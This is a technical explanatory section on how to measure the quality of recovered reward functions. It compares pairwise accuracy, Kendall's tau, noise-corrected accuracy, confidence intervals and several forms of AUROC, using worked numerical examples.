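For example, the shifted reward in the earlier table gives the Moon pictures 7.0 and the physics 5.5, and gives Paris −1 and Lyon −5. Replace the Moon scores with their exponentials, 1,097 and 245, and divide the France scores by 1,000. The Moon margin grows from 1.5 to 852 and the France margin shrinks from 4 to 0.004, but accuracy is still 1. Unlike adding a constant for each prompt, these changes alter the predicted choice probabilities and the policy that training would produce. Pairwise accuracy can't detect them.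 (Threshold accuracy, which calls a single output good if its score passes a cut-off, can change even when someone only adds a constant.)

Because it depends only on order, pairwise accuracy is closely related to Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that dates from 1938. With n outputs for a prompt there are M = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Let C be the number that r̂ and r* order the same way and D the number that they order oppositely. Tau is (C − D)/M. If there are no ties, D = M − C, and accuracy a is C/M, so

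τ = (C − (M − C)) / M = 2C/M − 1 = 2a − 1

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) derives this relation for machine translation, where researchers had used both measures. An accuracy of 0.5 corresponds to a tau of 0, and an accuracy of 0.90 to a tau of 0.80. If ties in r̂ earn half credit, 2a − 1 still equals (C − D)/M, but the relation fails for versions of tau that divide by something other than M when there are ties.

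Suppose the true order of five outputs, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E. One recovered reward swaps only B and C, and another swaps only A and B. Each orders nine of the ten pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 9/10 and a tau of 0.8. But someone who keeps only the top-scoring output gets A with the first reward and B with the second, and the loss from keeping B instead of A depends on how far apart they are under r*.

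Accuracy is also coarse when there are few outputs. Five outputs make ten pairs, so accuracy can take only eleven values, from 0/10 to 10/10. Thompson and colleagues found the same problem when they compared 21 automatic metrics by how well each ordered 14 translation systems. The 14 systems make 91 pairs, but the metrics had only 11 distinct accuracies, and five metrics shared one value. Their alternative, soft pairwise accuracy, gives partial credit for each pair according to how closely the statistical confidence computed from the metric's scores matches that computed from the human scores. It gave all 21 metrics different values.

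### One preferred output against several rejected ones

Some tests require the preferred output to beat several rejected ones at once. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, define ranking accuracy for a preferred output y⁺ and K rejected outputs as the share of prompts for which

r̂(x, y⁺) > the highest of r̂(x, y₁⁻), …, r̂(x, y_K⁻)

The inequality is strict, so a tie for first place counts as an error, and a reward that gives every output the same score gets 0%. With K = 1, the metric is ordinary pairwise accuracy without credit for ties. A reward that scores outputs at random ranks each of the K + 1 outputs first equally often, so its expected accuracy is 1/(K + 1), which is 50% for one rejected output, 25% for three (as in most of RewardBench 2) and 20% for four.

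In the five-output example, A is preferred and the other four are rejected, so the order A, C, B, D, E passes the stricter test and B, A, C, D, E fails. This test distinguishes two rewards that pairwise accuracy could not, but it doesn't measure how r̂ orders the rejected outputs.

Neither score determines the other. Suppose each prompt has three rejected outputs and r̂ orders 90% of the pairs correctly, making 30 errors per 100 prompts. The stricter score is 70% if the errors fall on 30 different prompts, but 90% if they fall three to a prompt, since only 10 prompts then fail. If every pair had an independent 10% chance of error, the expected score would be 0.9³, or about 73%. To compare results from the two kinds of test, an evaluator needs the scores r̂ gave the individual outputs.

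### Noisy labels

So far the labels have been correct by assumption. Suppose instead that each label has a chance e of being flipped, and let a be the accuracy r̂ would have on correct labels. Then r̂ matches a label either when both are right or when both are wrong, so the evaluator observes

a_obs = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With accuracy a = 0.90 on correct labels and a flip rate of e = 0.25, the measured accuracy is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. A perfect reward would score 0.75. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator of human feedback, includes experiments with flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, at which a perfect reward would score 1, 0.825, 0.75 and 0.65. A reward no better than chance scores 0.50 at any flip rate.

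Solving for a gives the correction

a = (a_obs − e) / (1 − 2e)

which turns 0.70 back into 0.90 if e is 0.25. The result is sensitive to e. If the evaluator wrongly believes that e is 0.20, the same 0.70 becomes 0.83.

The correction also assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that people make more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality, and simulates annotators whose chance of a correct label is σ(β × gap), where gap is the absolute difference in true reward. At β = 0 the labels are random, and as β grows they approach perfect accuracy. r̂ also tends to fail on close pairs, so its errors then fall on the same pairs as the annotators' errors.

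Suppose half the pairs are far apart, with a flip rate of 0.10 and a true accuracy of 1, and half are close, with a flip rate of 0.40 and a true accuracy of 0.80. The average flip rate is still 0.25, and the average true accuracy is still 0.90. The observed accuracy is 0.90 on the distant pairs and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 on the close ones, or 0.73 overall. Applying the correction with e = 0.25 gives 0.96, which is higher than the true 0.90. Correcting each half separately gives the true accuracies, 1 and 0.80, but requires a flip rate for each half.

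If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the evaluator can calculate the best expected score from the reference rewards. The reference matches a label with probability σ(|r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)|), so the ceiling is the average of this quantity over the test pairs. A test split equally between pairs like the Moon example (gap 1.5) and pairs like the France example (gap 4) has a ceiling of (0.82 + 0.98)/2 = 0.90. If the reference rewards were half as large, the order would be the same but the ceiling would be (0.68 + 0.88)/2 = 0.78, so the evaluator can't calculate the ceiling from the true order alone.

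Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show how low the accuracy of r* itself can be. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as r* and sampled 300,000 pairs of answers, with both answers in each pair coming from the same language model. They drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of them contradicted the order given by r*, so r* would have an accuracy of about 66.4%. A recovered reward that scored 66% on the same labels would therefore do nearly as well as r*.

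### How often people agree

For human labels, nobody knows r* or the flip rate, so the usual substitute is the rate at which annotators agree. *DMoERM* (2024) puts this rate at 60–75% for most preference data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students who labelled 300 pairs of Chinese answers agreed nearly 80% of the time. Part of the variation comes from the labelling procedure. In *DMoERM*, annotators agreed more often on which of two texts was better when they first scored each text on five points, such as readability and logic.

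The ceiling on pairwise accuracy can be higher than the rate at which annotators agree, though people often treat the two as equal. Let p be the chance that an annotator picks the more popular output of a pair. Two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², whereas a reward that always scores the popular output higher matches a single annotator with probability p. If p is 0.8 for every pair, annotators agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. If annotators are instead unanimous on 36% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, they still agree 68% of the time, but the ceiling is 0.36 + 0.32 = 68%. These two cases are the extremes for a given agreement rate q, so the ceiling lies between q and (1 + √(2q − 1))/2.

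InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which puts the limit on accuracy between 73% and 84%. The reward models' accuracy of 72.4% may therefore have been close to the limit or more than ten points below it.

Some of the noise comes from people disagreeing with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected choices between two answers to a person's own question, one of which drew on stored facts about that person. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They did so in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called an answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their reward model only on the strong preferences. This is a sensible way to raise the highest accuracy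 a model could be expected to reach, but a test without slight preferences is also easier. With so few repeats, the difference between the two groups could also be chance.

Labels based on checkable mistakes can be far more reliable. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) had three annotators judge 50 of the items in the original RewardBench that ten leading reward models most often got wrong. The majority vote matched the benchmark's label 98% of the time. If a reward model scores 75% on such a test, most of its misses are its own errors rather than errors in the labels.

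In *TaP*, language models used as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people. High agreement does not guarantee correct labels, though, because annotators that share a bias will agree even when they are wrong.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Even labels without any random error can be impossible to match. Suppose the labels put A over B, B over C, and C over A. A reward that got all three right would need three positive margins, but

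( r̂(A) − r̂(B) ) + ( r̂(B) − r̂(C) ) + ( r̂(C) − r̂(A) ) = 0

and three positive numbers can't add up to zero. No scalar reward can satisfy more than two of the three comparisons, so the ceiling is 2/3. If each label is also only the choice of two people in three, as in the earlier example of a cycle, the best reward matches two comparisons at a rate of 2/3 and one at 1/3. Its accuracy on individual votes is then 5/9, or 56%.

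A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. If one person ranks the outputs A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, a reward function can reproduce a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. It also proves that with three or more labelers who rank outputs at random according to a standard probability model, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows. But one cycle may lower accuracy very little. A hundred outputs make 4,950 pairs, and a single three-way cycle forces an error on only one of them.

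There is less evidence on how common cycles are in real preferences. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) represent each output by several numbers instead of one, which lets their model predict cycles. The model was almost perfect on a test of cycles where Bradley–Terry rewards did about as well as guessing. However, they built the cycles from the UltraFeedback dataset by changing the criterion of quality from one comparison to the next, so the test does not measure how often people's choices form cycles.

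The Bradley–Terry model can also fail when there is no cycle in the order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that the model holds exactly when the log-odds of the choices add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. If people choose A over B and B over C two times in three, the model requires them to choose A over C 80% of the time, as in the earlier example. If the real figure is 60%, no reward reproduces all three probabilities. But any reward that ranks A above B above C orders all three pairs as the majority does, so its pairwise accuracy against majority labels is 1.

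### Sampling error

An accuracy measured on a few hundred pairs is an estimate of the accuracy on all the pairs the evaluator might have drawn. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for language-model tests. When pairs are independent and each is simply right or wrong, the standard error and 95% confidence interval are

SE = √( a(1 − a) / n ) and a ± 1.96 × SE

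For an accuracy of 0.85 on 500 pairs, SE = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = 0.016, so the interval is about ±3 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 4,900 pairs. Correcting for label noise widens the interval because the correction divides by 1 − 2e. For example, an observed accuracy of 0.70 on 500 pairs has an interval of ±4 points. If e is 0.25, the corrected accuracy is 0.90 and its interval is ±8 points, even if the evaluator knows e exactly.

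Pairs that share a prompt are usually not independent. If r̂ badly overrates output E, it may get all four of E's pairs wrong, and if it misunderstands the prompt, it may get most of the ten wrong. Ten such pairs carry less information than ten pairs from different prompts. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. Let s be 1 for a correct pair and 0 for a wrong one, and let s̄ be the average. Then

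SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum covers every i and j that are different pairs from the same prompt, counting each combination in both directions. The added term is positive when results for the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together.

Suppose the 500 pairs come from 50 prompts with five outputs each, and results for pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. Each pair shares its prompt with nine others, so the squared standard error grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the interval widens from ±3 to ±6 points. If the correlation were 1, the 500 pairs would give only as much information as 50 independent pairs, and the interval would be ±10 points. Miller found a similarly large effect in practice on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

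To compare two rewards, the evaluator should run both on the same pairs and look at where they differ. Suppose they give these results on 500 independent pairs:

| | Reward 2 correct | Reward 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 correct | 405 | 30 |
| Reward 1 wrong | 15 | 50 |

Reward 1 has an accuracy of 435/500 = 0.87 and reward 2 has 420/500 = 0.84. If we treated these as two separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.87 × 0.13/500 + 0.84 × 0.16/500) = 0.022. The interval for the difference would be 3 ± 4.4 points, which includes zero.

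The paired test instead gives each pair a difference d, which is +1 if only reward 1 is correct, −1 if only reward 2 is correct, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is (30 − 15)/500 = 0.03, as before. Its variance is 45/500 − 0.03² = 0.089, so the standard error of the average is √(0.089/500) = 0.013. The interval is now ±2.6 points, from 0.4 to 5.6, and excludes zero. It is narrower because the 455 pairs on which the rewards were both right or both wrong add noise to each accuracy but not to the difference between them. If several pairs share a prompt, the evaluator calculates the standard error by adding up the values of d − 0.03 within each prompt, squaring each total, adding the squares, taking the square root and dividing by n.

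With more than two rewards, repeated paired tests will produce false positives. With ten equally good rewards, there are 45 pairs to compare, and about two of them would look significant by chance at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead uses a repeated-measures analysis of variance, a single test of whether any of the models differ. With only two models, it gives the same conclusion as the paired test.

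## Computing AUROC, and the three things it can mean

When a reference labels individual outputs as good or bad, as an automatic answer check does, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well r̂ separates the two groups. Papers on reward functions use the name for at least three different calculations, often without specifying which, and the results for the same r̂ can differ widely.

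### From a cut-off to a curve

Suppose three prompts have one good and one bad output each, and r̂ gives them these scores:

| Prompt | Good output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 |

The good output scores higher for every prompt, so pairwise accuracy is 1.00. We then pool all six outputs and classify an output as good if its score is at or above a cut-off. The true positive rate is the share of good outputs classified as good, and the false positive rate is the share of bad outputs classified as good. We lower the cut-off to admit one more output at a time. The last two columns, threshold accuracy and F1, measure how well each cut-off works as a classifier, and we discuss them later in this section.

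| Cut-off | Output admitted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Threshold accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 | none | 0 | 0 | 3/6 | 0 |
| 5 | good | 1/3 | 0 | 4/6 | 0.50 |
| 4 | bad | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/6 | 0.40 |
| 2 | good | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/6 | 0.67 |
| 1 | bad | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/6 | 0.57 |
| −1 | good | 1 | 2/3 | 4/6 | 0.75 |
| −2 | bad | 1 | 1 | 3/6 | 0.67 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal one. Each good output moves the curve up by 1/3, and each bad output moves it right by 1/3. A step to the right adds a strip of area 1/3 wide and as high as the true positive rate at that point. The strips have heights 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so

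AUROC = 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 + 1) = 2/3

The height of a strip is also the share of good outputs that score above the bad output just admitted. The area averages this share over all the bad outputs, so it equals the chance that a random good output outscores a random bad one. With n₊ good outputs and n₋ bad ones,

AUROC = U / (n₊ n₋), where U = number of good–bad combinations in which the good output scores higher + ½ × number of ties

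In the example, 5 is higher than all three bad scores, 2 is higher than two of them and −1 is higher than one, so U = 6 and AUROC = 6/9. The half credit for ties also comes from the curve. If a good and a bad output have the same score, they pass the cut-off together, so the curve crosses a rectangle diagonally, with half of its area below the curve.

U is the statistic that Mann and Whitney introduced in 1947 to test whether the values in one group tend to exceed those in another. To calculate it without comparing every good output with every bad one, an evaluator can rank all the outputs from lowest to highest, add up the ranks of the good ones, and subtract n₊(n₊ + 1)/2. The good outputs here have ranks 6, 4 and 2, so U = 12 − 6 = 6.

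### Pooled AUROC mixes the prompts

Pooled AUROC applies this calculation to the outputs for all prompts at once, as in the example. The result is only 0.67, even though the reward orders every preference pair correctly, because it makes three errors between prompts: the good scores 2 and −1 are below the bad score 4, and the good score −1 is also below the bad score 1. A Bradley–Terry reward includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so such errors may reflect those constants rather than a flaw in r̂. In the earlier table of Moon and France answers, these constants alone lower pooled AUROC from 1 for r* to 0.75 for the shifted reward.

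Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into two parts. Let λ be the share of good–bad combinations in which both outputs answer the same prompt. Then

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC over same-prompt combinations) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC over different-prompt combinations)

For the three prompts, this is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The same-prompt share falls quickly as the number of prompts grows. With 100 prompts that each have five good and five bad outputs, there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 combinations, of which only 2,500 share a prompt. λ is 0.01, so pooled AUROC depends almost entirely on comparisons between outputs from different prompts.

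A score can therefore have a high pooled AUROC without ranking the outputs for any prompt. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten score 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten score 0. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in 9 × 9 = 81, ties in 18 and scores lower in one. Counting each tie as half, pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, but AUROC for each question alone is 0.50 because the score depends only on the question.

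Another reward, applied to the same twenty answers, scores every right answer 1 point above every wrong answer to the same question, but also adds 10 points to every answer to the hard question. The one right answer to the hard question outscores all ten wrong answers. The nine right answers to the easy question outscore only the easy question's one wrong answer. Pooled AUROC is (10 + 9)/100 = 0.19. An evaluator who relied on it would choose the reward that can't separate right answers from wrong ones over this one, which always ranks right answers above wrong answers to the same question. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of this reversal when a test mixes easy and hard subsets, and relates it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

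Bulut found a large gap between pooled and within-problem AUROC in real data. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, predicted whether an attempt at a mathematics problem would succeed after the first four tokens of the attempt. Pooled AUROC was 0.849 on 128 problems with eight attempts each. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, using 256 attempts at each, the average within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.466 to 0.527. The two figures come from different sets of attempts, but those 22 problems contained 94% of all the failures, so the other problems probably did not contain a strong signal. The probe had mostly learned which problems were hard. In a separate dataset of 192,315 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted each answer's correctness from the success rate of the other attempts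 at the same problem. This reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873 without using the answer itself.

Some tests have only one output per prompt, which makes λ zero. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) reports AUROC for reward scores on solutions that a base model produced by greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it gives one solution per problem. A higher AUROC on those solutions could mean that the reward model is better at recognising correct work, or better at recognising problems the base model can solve.

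Pooled AUROC is the right measure when someone will compare outputs across prompts, for example to keep the best tenth of a mixed dataset. *Poolwise* (2026) evaluates reward models for this kind of selection. Pooled AUROC also suits a verifier, a model trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, because a probability of 0.8 should mean the same thing for every prompt. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines AUROC over single answers in this way, and separately reports how often the verifier's top-scoring answer to a problem is correct. The second measure is needed because a verifier that only recognises easy problems could still have a high AUROC.

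### Within-prompt AUROC compares like with like

To test whether r̂ can order the outputs for a single prompt, the evaluator computes AUROC separately for each prompt and averages the results. Zhou and colleagues weight all questions equally, give ties half credit, and leave out questions whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, since these have no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare.

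For a single prompt, AUROC is the share of pairs of one good and one bad output that r̂ orders correctly. Within-prompt AUROC therefore equals pairwise accuracy averaged over prompts if the test includes every such pair. In Frick and colleagues' benchmark, a prompt with 16 right and 16 wrong answers has 256 pairs. They sampled five pairs per prompt to measure accuracy, so that they could use the same test for language-model judges, which compare answers two at a time. Accuracy on those five pairs is a noisy estimate of the prompt's AUROC.

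The average AUROC across prompts can depend on how they are weighted. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives equal weight to each combination of a good and a bad output for the same prompt, rather than to each prompt. Suppose one prompt has five good and five bad outputs and an AUROC of 0.6, while another has nine good outputs, one bad output and an AUROC of 1. Weighting the prompts equally gives an average of 0.80. The first prompt has 25 combinations and the second has 9, so weighting the combinations equally gives (0.6 × 25 + 1 × 9)/34 = 0.71.

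Taubenfeld and colleagues had a practical reason to stay within each question. They sampled 30 answers to each question, obtained the language model's confidence in every answer, and used the confidence to weight a vote among the answers. They compared four ways of obtaining the confidence, averaged over nine models and four datasets:

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Correct order within questions | Reduction in answers needed |
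|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates its answer 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model rates its answer 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of rating its answer as true | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, so lower is better. The best-calibrated method saved the least, whereas the methods that better ordered answers within a question saved more, across all four methods. Four is a small sample, and the comparison was with calibration rather than pooled AUROC. But we should expect this result, because a vote among answers to one question can't benefit from a score that only identifies easy questions.

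Zhou and colleagues tested both abilities for five language models and four measures of certainty based on next-token probabilities. To compare questions, they calculated how often the question with the higher success rate also had the higher average certainty. This figure exceeded within-question AUROC for all twenty combinations of model and measure. For GPT-OSS-20B, within-question AUROC was close to chance on all four measures. These scores aren't reward functions, but a reward model could have the same weakness, and a pooled figure would hide it.

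Papers can use "within" for different calculations, including ones that mix prompts. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a language model will solve a problem before it tries. Its "intra-context AUC" compares different problems for a fixed version of the language model, so in the terms used here it mixes prompts. Its pairwise accuracy compares versions of the language model on a fixed problem. In one test, a standard value model had an AUC of 0.840 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.675, while one retrained from scratch at every step had 0.757 and 0.876. The order of the two value models reverses between the measures, so an evaluator needs to know what each comparison holds fixed.

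### Rescaling each prompt before pooling

Frick and colleagues use a compromise. Before calculating a ROC curve, they rescale the scores of the 32 answers to each prompt so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This min–max normalisation doesn't change the curve for a single prompt, so it only makes sense if they then pool the prompts.

The rescaling removes any constant or scale that r̂ applied to a whole prompt. In the three-prompt example, every good output becomes 1 and every bad one becomes 0, which raises pooled AUROC from 0.67 to 1. But the result can still differ from within-prompt AUROC, because one extreme score squeezes all the others together:

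| Prompt | Scores of good outputs | Scores of bad outputs | Good, rescaled | Bad, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 3 | 2, 0 | 1, 0.3 | 0.2, 0 |
| B | 5, 4 | 3, 0 | 1, 0.8 | 0.6, 0 |

The order is perfect within both prompts, but after rescaling, the good output with 0.3 falls below the bad output with 0.6, so pooled AUROC is 15/16 = 0.94. The high score of 10 caused this error, even though a good output received it. If every output for a prompt has the same score, min–max normalisation divides zero by zero, and the evaluator has to choose a value. Within-prompt AUROC avoids both problems.

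### Pair-difference AUROC uses margins

When only pairs have labels, an evaluator can still calculate AUROC by treating each pair as one example. Its score is the reward of the first output minus that of the second, and it counts as positive if the first output is the preferred one. Entering every pair in both orders ensures that there are negative examples too. A pair with margin m then produces a positive example with score m and a negative one with score −m. If mᵢ and mⱼ are two margins drawn at random from the test,

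AUROC = P(mᵢ > −mⱼ) + ½ P(mᵢ = −mⱼ) = P(mᵢ + mⱼ > 0) + ½ P(mᵢ + mⱼ = 0)

This AUROC is the chance that two random margins add up to more than zero, plus half the chance that they add up to exactly zero. A correct pair outweighs a wrong one only if its margin is larger in absolute value.

Suppose one recovered reward has margins of 3, 2 and −1 on three pairs, and another has margins of 1, 1 and −4. Both order two of the three pairs correctly, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 2/3. The table shows how many negative examples each positive example outscores.

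| Margins | Positive scores | Negative scores | Correct combinations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −1 | 3, 2, −1 | −3, −2, 1 | 3 + 3 + 2 | 8/9 |
| 1, 1, −4 | 1, 1, −4 | −1, −1, 4 | 2 + 2 + 0 | 4/9 |

Pair-difference AUROC therefore penalises confident errors. The reward with the margin of −4 even scores below 0.5, although it orders most pairs correctly.

AUROC can also be computed from the Wilcoxon signed-rank statistic, W, which is the sum of the ranks of the positive margins when all margins are ranked by absolute size, from smallest to largest. If there are N pairs, none with a margin of zero, and N₊ of them have positive margins, then AUROC = (2W − N₊)/N². For margins of 3, 2 and −1, the positive margins have ranks 3 and 2, so W = 5 and AUROC = (10 − 2)/9 = 8/9.

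Some evaluators may instead enter each pair once, in a random order. The order has little effect on the AUROC with hundreds of pairs, but it can change the result a great deal with only a few. For example, the margins 1, 1 and −4 give an AUROC of either 0 or 0.5, depending on the orders drawn.

A constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels in the margins, so pair-difference AUROC avoids the main problem of pooled AUROC. But it depends on the relative scale of r̂ across prompts. If the third prompt's scores in the first example were four times as large, the margins would be 3, 2 and −4, and AUROC would fall from 8/9 to 4/9 with no change in the order of any pair. The measure is useful if a large margin is supposed to indicate a clear preference, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. If the scale of r̂ is arbitrary for each prompt, pairwise accuracy is safer.

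In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) searched for promising molecules by asking a chemist to compare them two at a time. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 80% of 1,200 comparisons and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times. Accuracy was 80.4% and AUROC was 0.90 on expert comparisons, versus 66.3% and 0.72 on comparisons generated from one of six mathematical functions.

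Dang and colleagues describe the test only as "accuracy and ROC AUC". The labels apply to pairs, not to single molecules, so the AUROC must use pairs as its examples. The numbers support this reading. If margins follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, accuracy is Φ(μ/s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The sum of two independent margins has mean 2μ and standard deviation √2 s, so pair-difference AUROC is Φ(√2 μ/s). Accuracies of 80.4% and 66.3% would then imply AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.72, both very close to the reported values. The figures do not show whether Dang and colleagues entered each pair in both orders, but with 240 test pairs the difference would be small.

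This conversion also helps with comparisons between papers. Here, an AUROC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 80% describe the same model on the same task, although the AUROC sounds better. *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), which also trained a model on chemists' comparisons, reports that AUROC for classifying pairs rose from 0.6 with 1,000 pairs to more than 0.74 with 5,000. If the margins were roughly normal, 0.74 would correspond to an accuracy of about 68%.

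Research on image quality has used both measures. *Perceptual Image Quality Assessment through Spectral Analysis of Error Representations* (2018) reports AUROC and the percentage of correct choices for telling the better image of a pair from the worse. It also reports a second AUROC, which tests whether the absolute difference between two images' scores is larger when their quality differs significantly than when it is similar. *Binocular Rivalry Oriented Predictive Auto-Encoding Network for Blind Stereoscopic Image Quality Measurement* (2019) uses the same two tests for 3D images. An evaluator could use the second test to check whether a recovered reward r̂ gives smaller margins to pairs that people called ties. Pairwise accuracy can't show this if it excludes ties.

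### Cut-offs, class balance and parts of the curve

AUROC summarises all cut-offs, but someone who uses r̂ as a filter has to choose one. Threshold accuracy is the share of outputs that the chosen cut-off classifies correctly. In the three-prompt example, r̂ orders every pair correctly, but the bad output for prompt 1 scores higher than the good outputs for the other two prompts, so no cut-off has a threshold accuracy above 4/6.

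Three cut-offs reach 4/6, and F1 gives them different scores. Let TP be the number of good outputs that pass, FP the number of bad outputs that pass, and FN the number of good outputs that fail. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A cut-off of 5 passes one good output and no bad ones, and rejects two good ones, so F1 is 2/(2 + 0 + 2) = 0.50. A cut-off of −1 passes all three good outputs and two bad ones, so F1 is 6/(6 + 2 + 0) = 0.75. F1 doesn't count the bad outputs a cut-off rejects, so it tends to be higher at lenient cut-offs. When half the outputs are good, calling every output good gives an F1 of 0.67 without using a reward function. An F1 near 0.67 on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence that r̂ has learned anything.

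Both measures depend on class balance, meaning the share of outputs that are good. Suppose a cut-off passes 80% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, and consider 1,000 outputs:

| Share good | TP | FP | FN | Threshold accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

When good outputs are rare, accuracy goes up and F1 goes down, while the point on the ROC curve stays the same. More than half of the outputs that pass are now bad, and rejecting everything would give an even higher accuracy, 0.90. AUROC doesn't change with the share of good outputs as long as the score distributions within the good and bad groups stay the same, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that most outputs above a useful cut-off are good.

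The evaluator should choose the cut-off on separate data, because picking the best one on the test set exaggerates performance, especially if the set is small. A common rule is to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which gives the two error rates equal weight. If letting through one harmful answer is worse than rejecting one good answer, the cut-off should be stricter.

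Much of the ROC curve may be irrelevant when only the highest-scoring outputs matter. Suppose a prompt has four good outputs (G) and four bad ones (B). One reward ranks them, from highest to lowest, as G G G B B B B G, and another ranks them as B G G G G B B B. Both rewards have an AUROC of 12/16 = 0.75, but the top output is good under the first and bad under the second.

Partial AUROC distinguishes them by measuring only part of the area, usually where the false positive rate is low. Up to a false positive rate of 1/4, the first reward has 75% of the available area and the second has none. Up to 1/2, the shares are 75% and 50%, so the size of the gap depends on the limit chosen. If two curves cross, the limit can also determine which reward scores higher. The evaluator should choose it based on the intended use, before looking at the results.

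### Converting Kendall's tau-b

Some papers compare rewards with good/bad labels using tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties, so the earlier rule τ = 2a − 1 does not hold. With C correctly ordered pairs, D wrongly ordered ones and M pairs in all,

τ_b = (C − D) / √( (M − ties in r̂) × (M − ties in the labels) )

Every two good outputs are tied in the labels, and so are every two bad ones. Only the n₊n₋ good–bad combinations are not. If r̂ has no ties, C − D is (2 × AUROC − 1) × n₊n₋, and the formula becomes

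τ_b = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √( n₊n₋ / M )

With n outputs, half of them good, n₊n₋ is n²/4 and M is n(n − 1)/2. For large n, the square root approaches √(1/2) = 0.71, so

AUROC ≈ ½ (1 + √2 × τ_b)

A perfect reward therefore has a tau-b of only about 0.71, and a tau-b of 0.50 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85. The maximum tau-b is higher for small sets (0.77 for six outputs) and lower for unbalanced labels. If 10% of a large set is good, the maximum is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.42. Applying the ordinary rule to a tau-b of 0.71 would give an accuracy of 0.85 for a reward that had made no errors.

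The conversion gives pooled AUROC if the researchers calculated tau-b over all prompts together, and within-prompt AUROC if they calculated it separately for each prompt.

### Which measure to use

The last two columns of the table show whether a result can change when someone adds a different constant to each prompt's scores or multiplies one prompt's scores by a positive number.

| To find out whether r̂ … | Use | Can change with constants? | Can change with scale? |
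|---|---|---|---|
| puts better outputs above worse ones for the same prompt | Pairwise accuracy or within-prompt AUROC | No | No |
| separates good from bad outputs across different prompts | Pooled AUROC | Yes | Yes |
| orders pairs correctly and avoids confident errors | Pair-difference AUROC | No | Yes |
| gives larger margins to clear preferences than to ties | AUROC on absolute margins | No | Yes |
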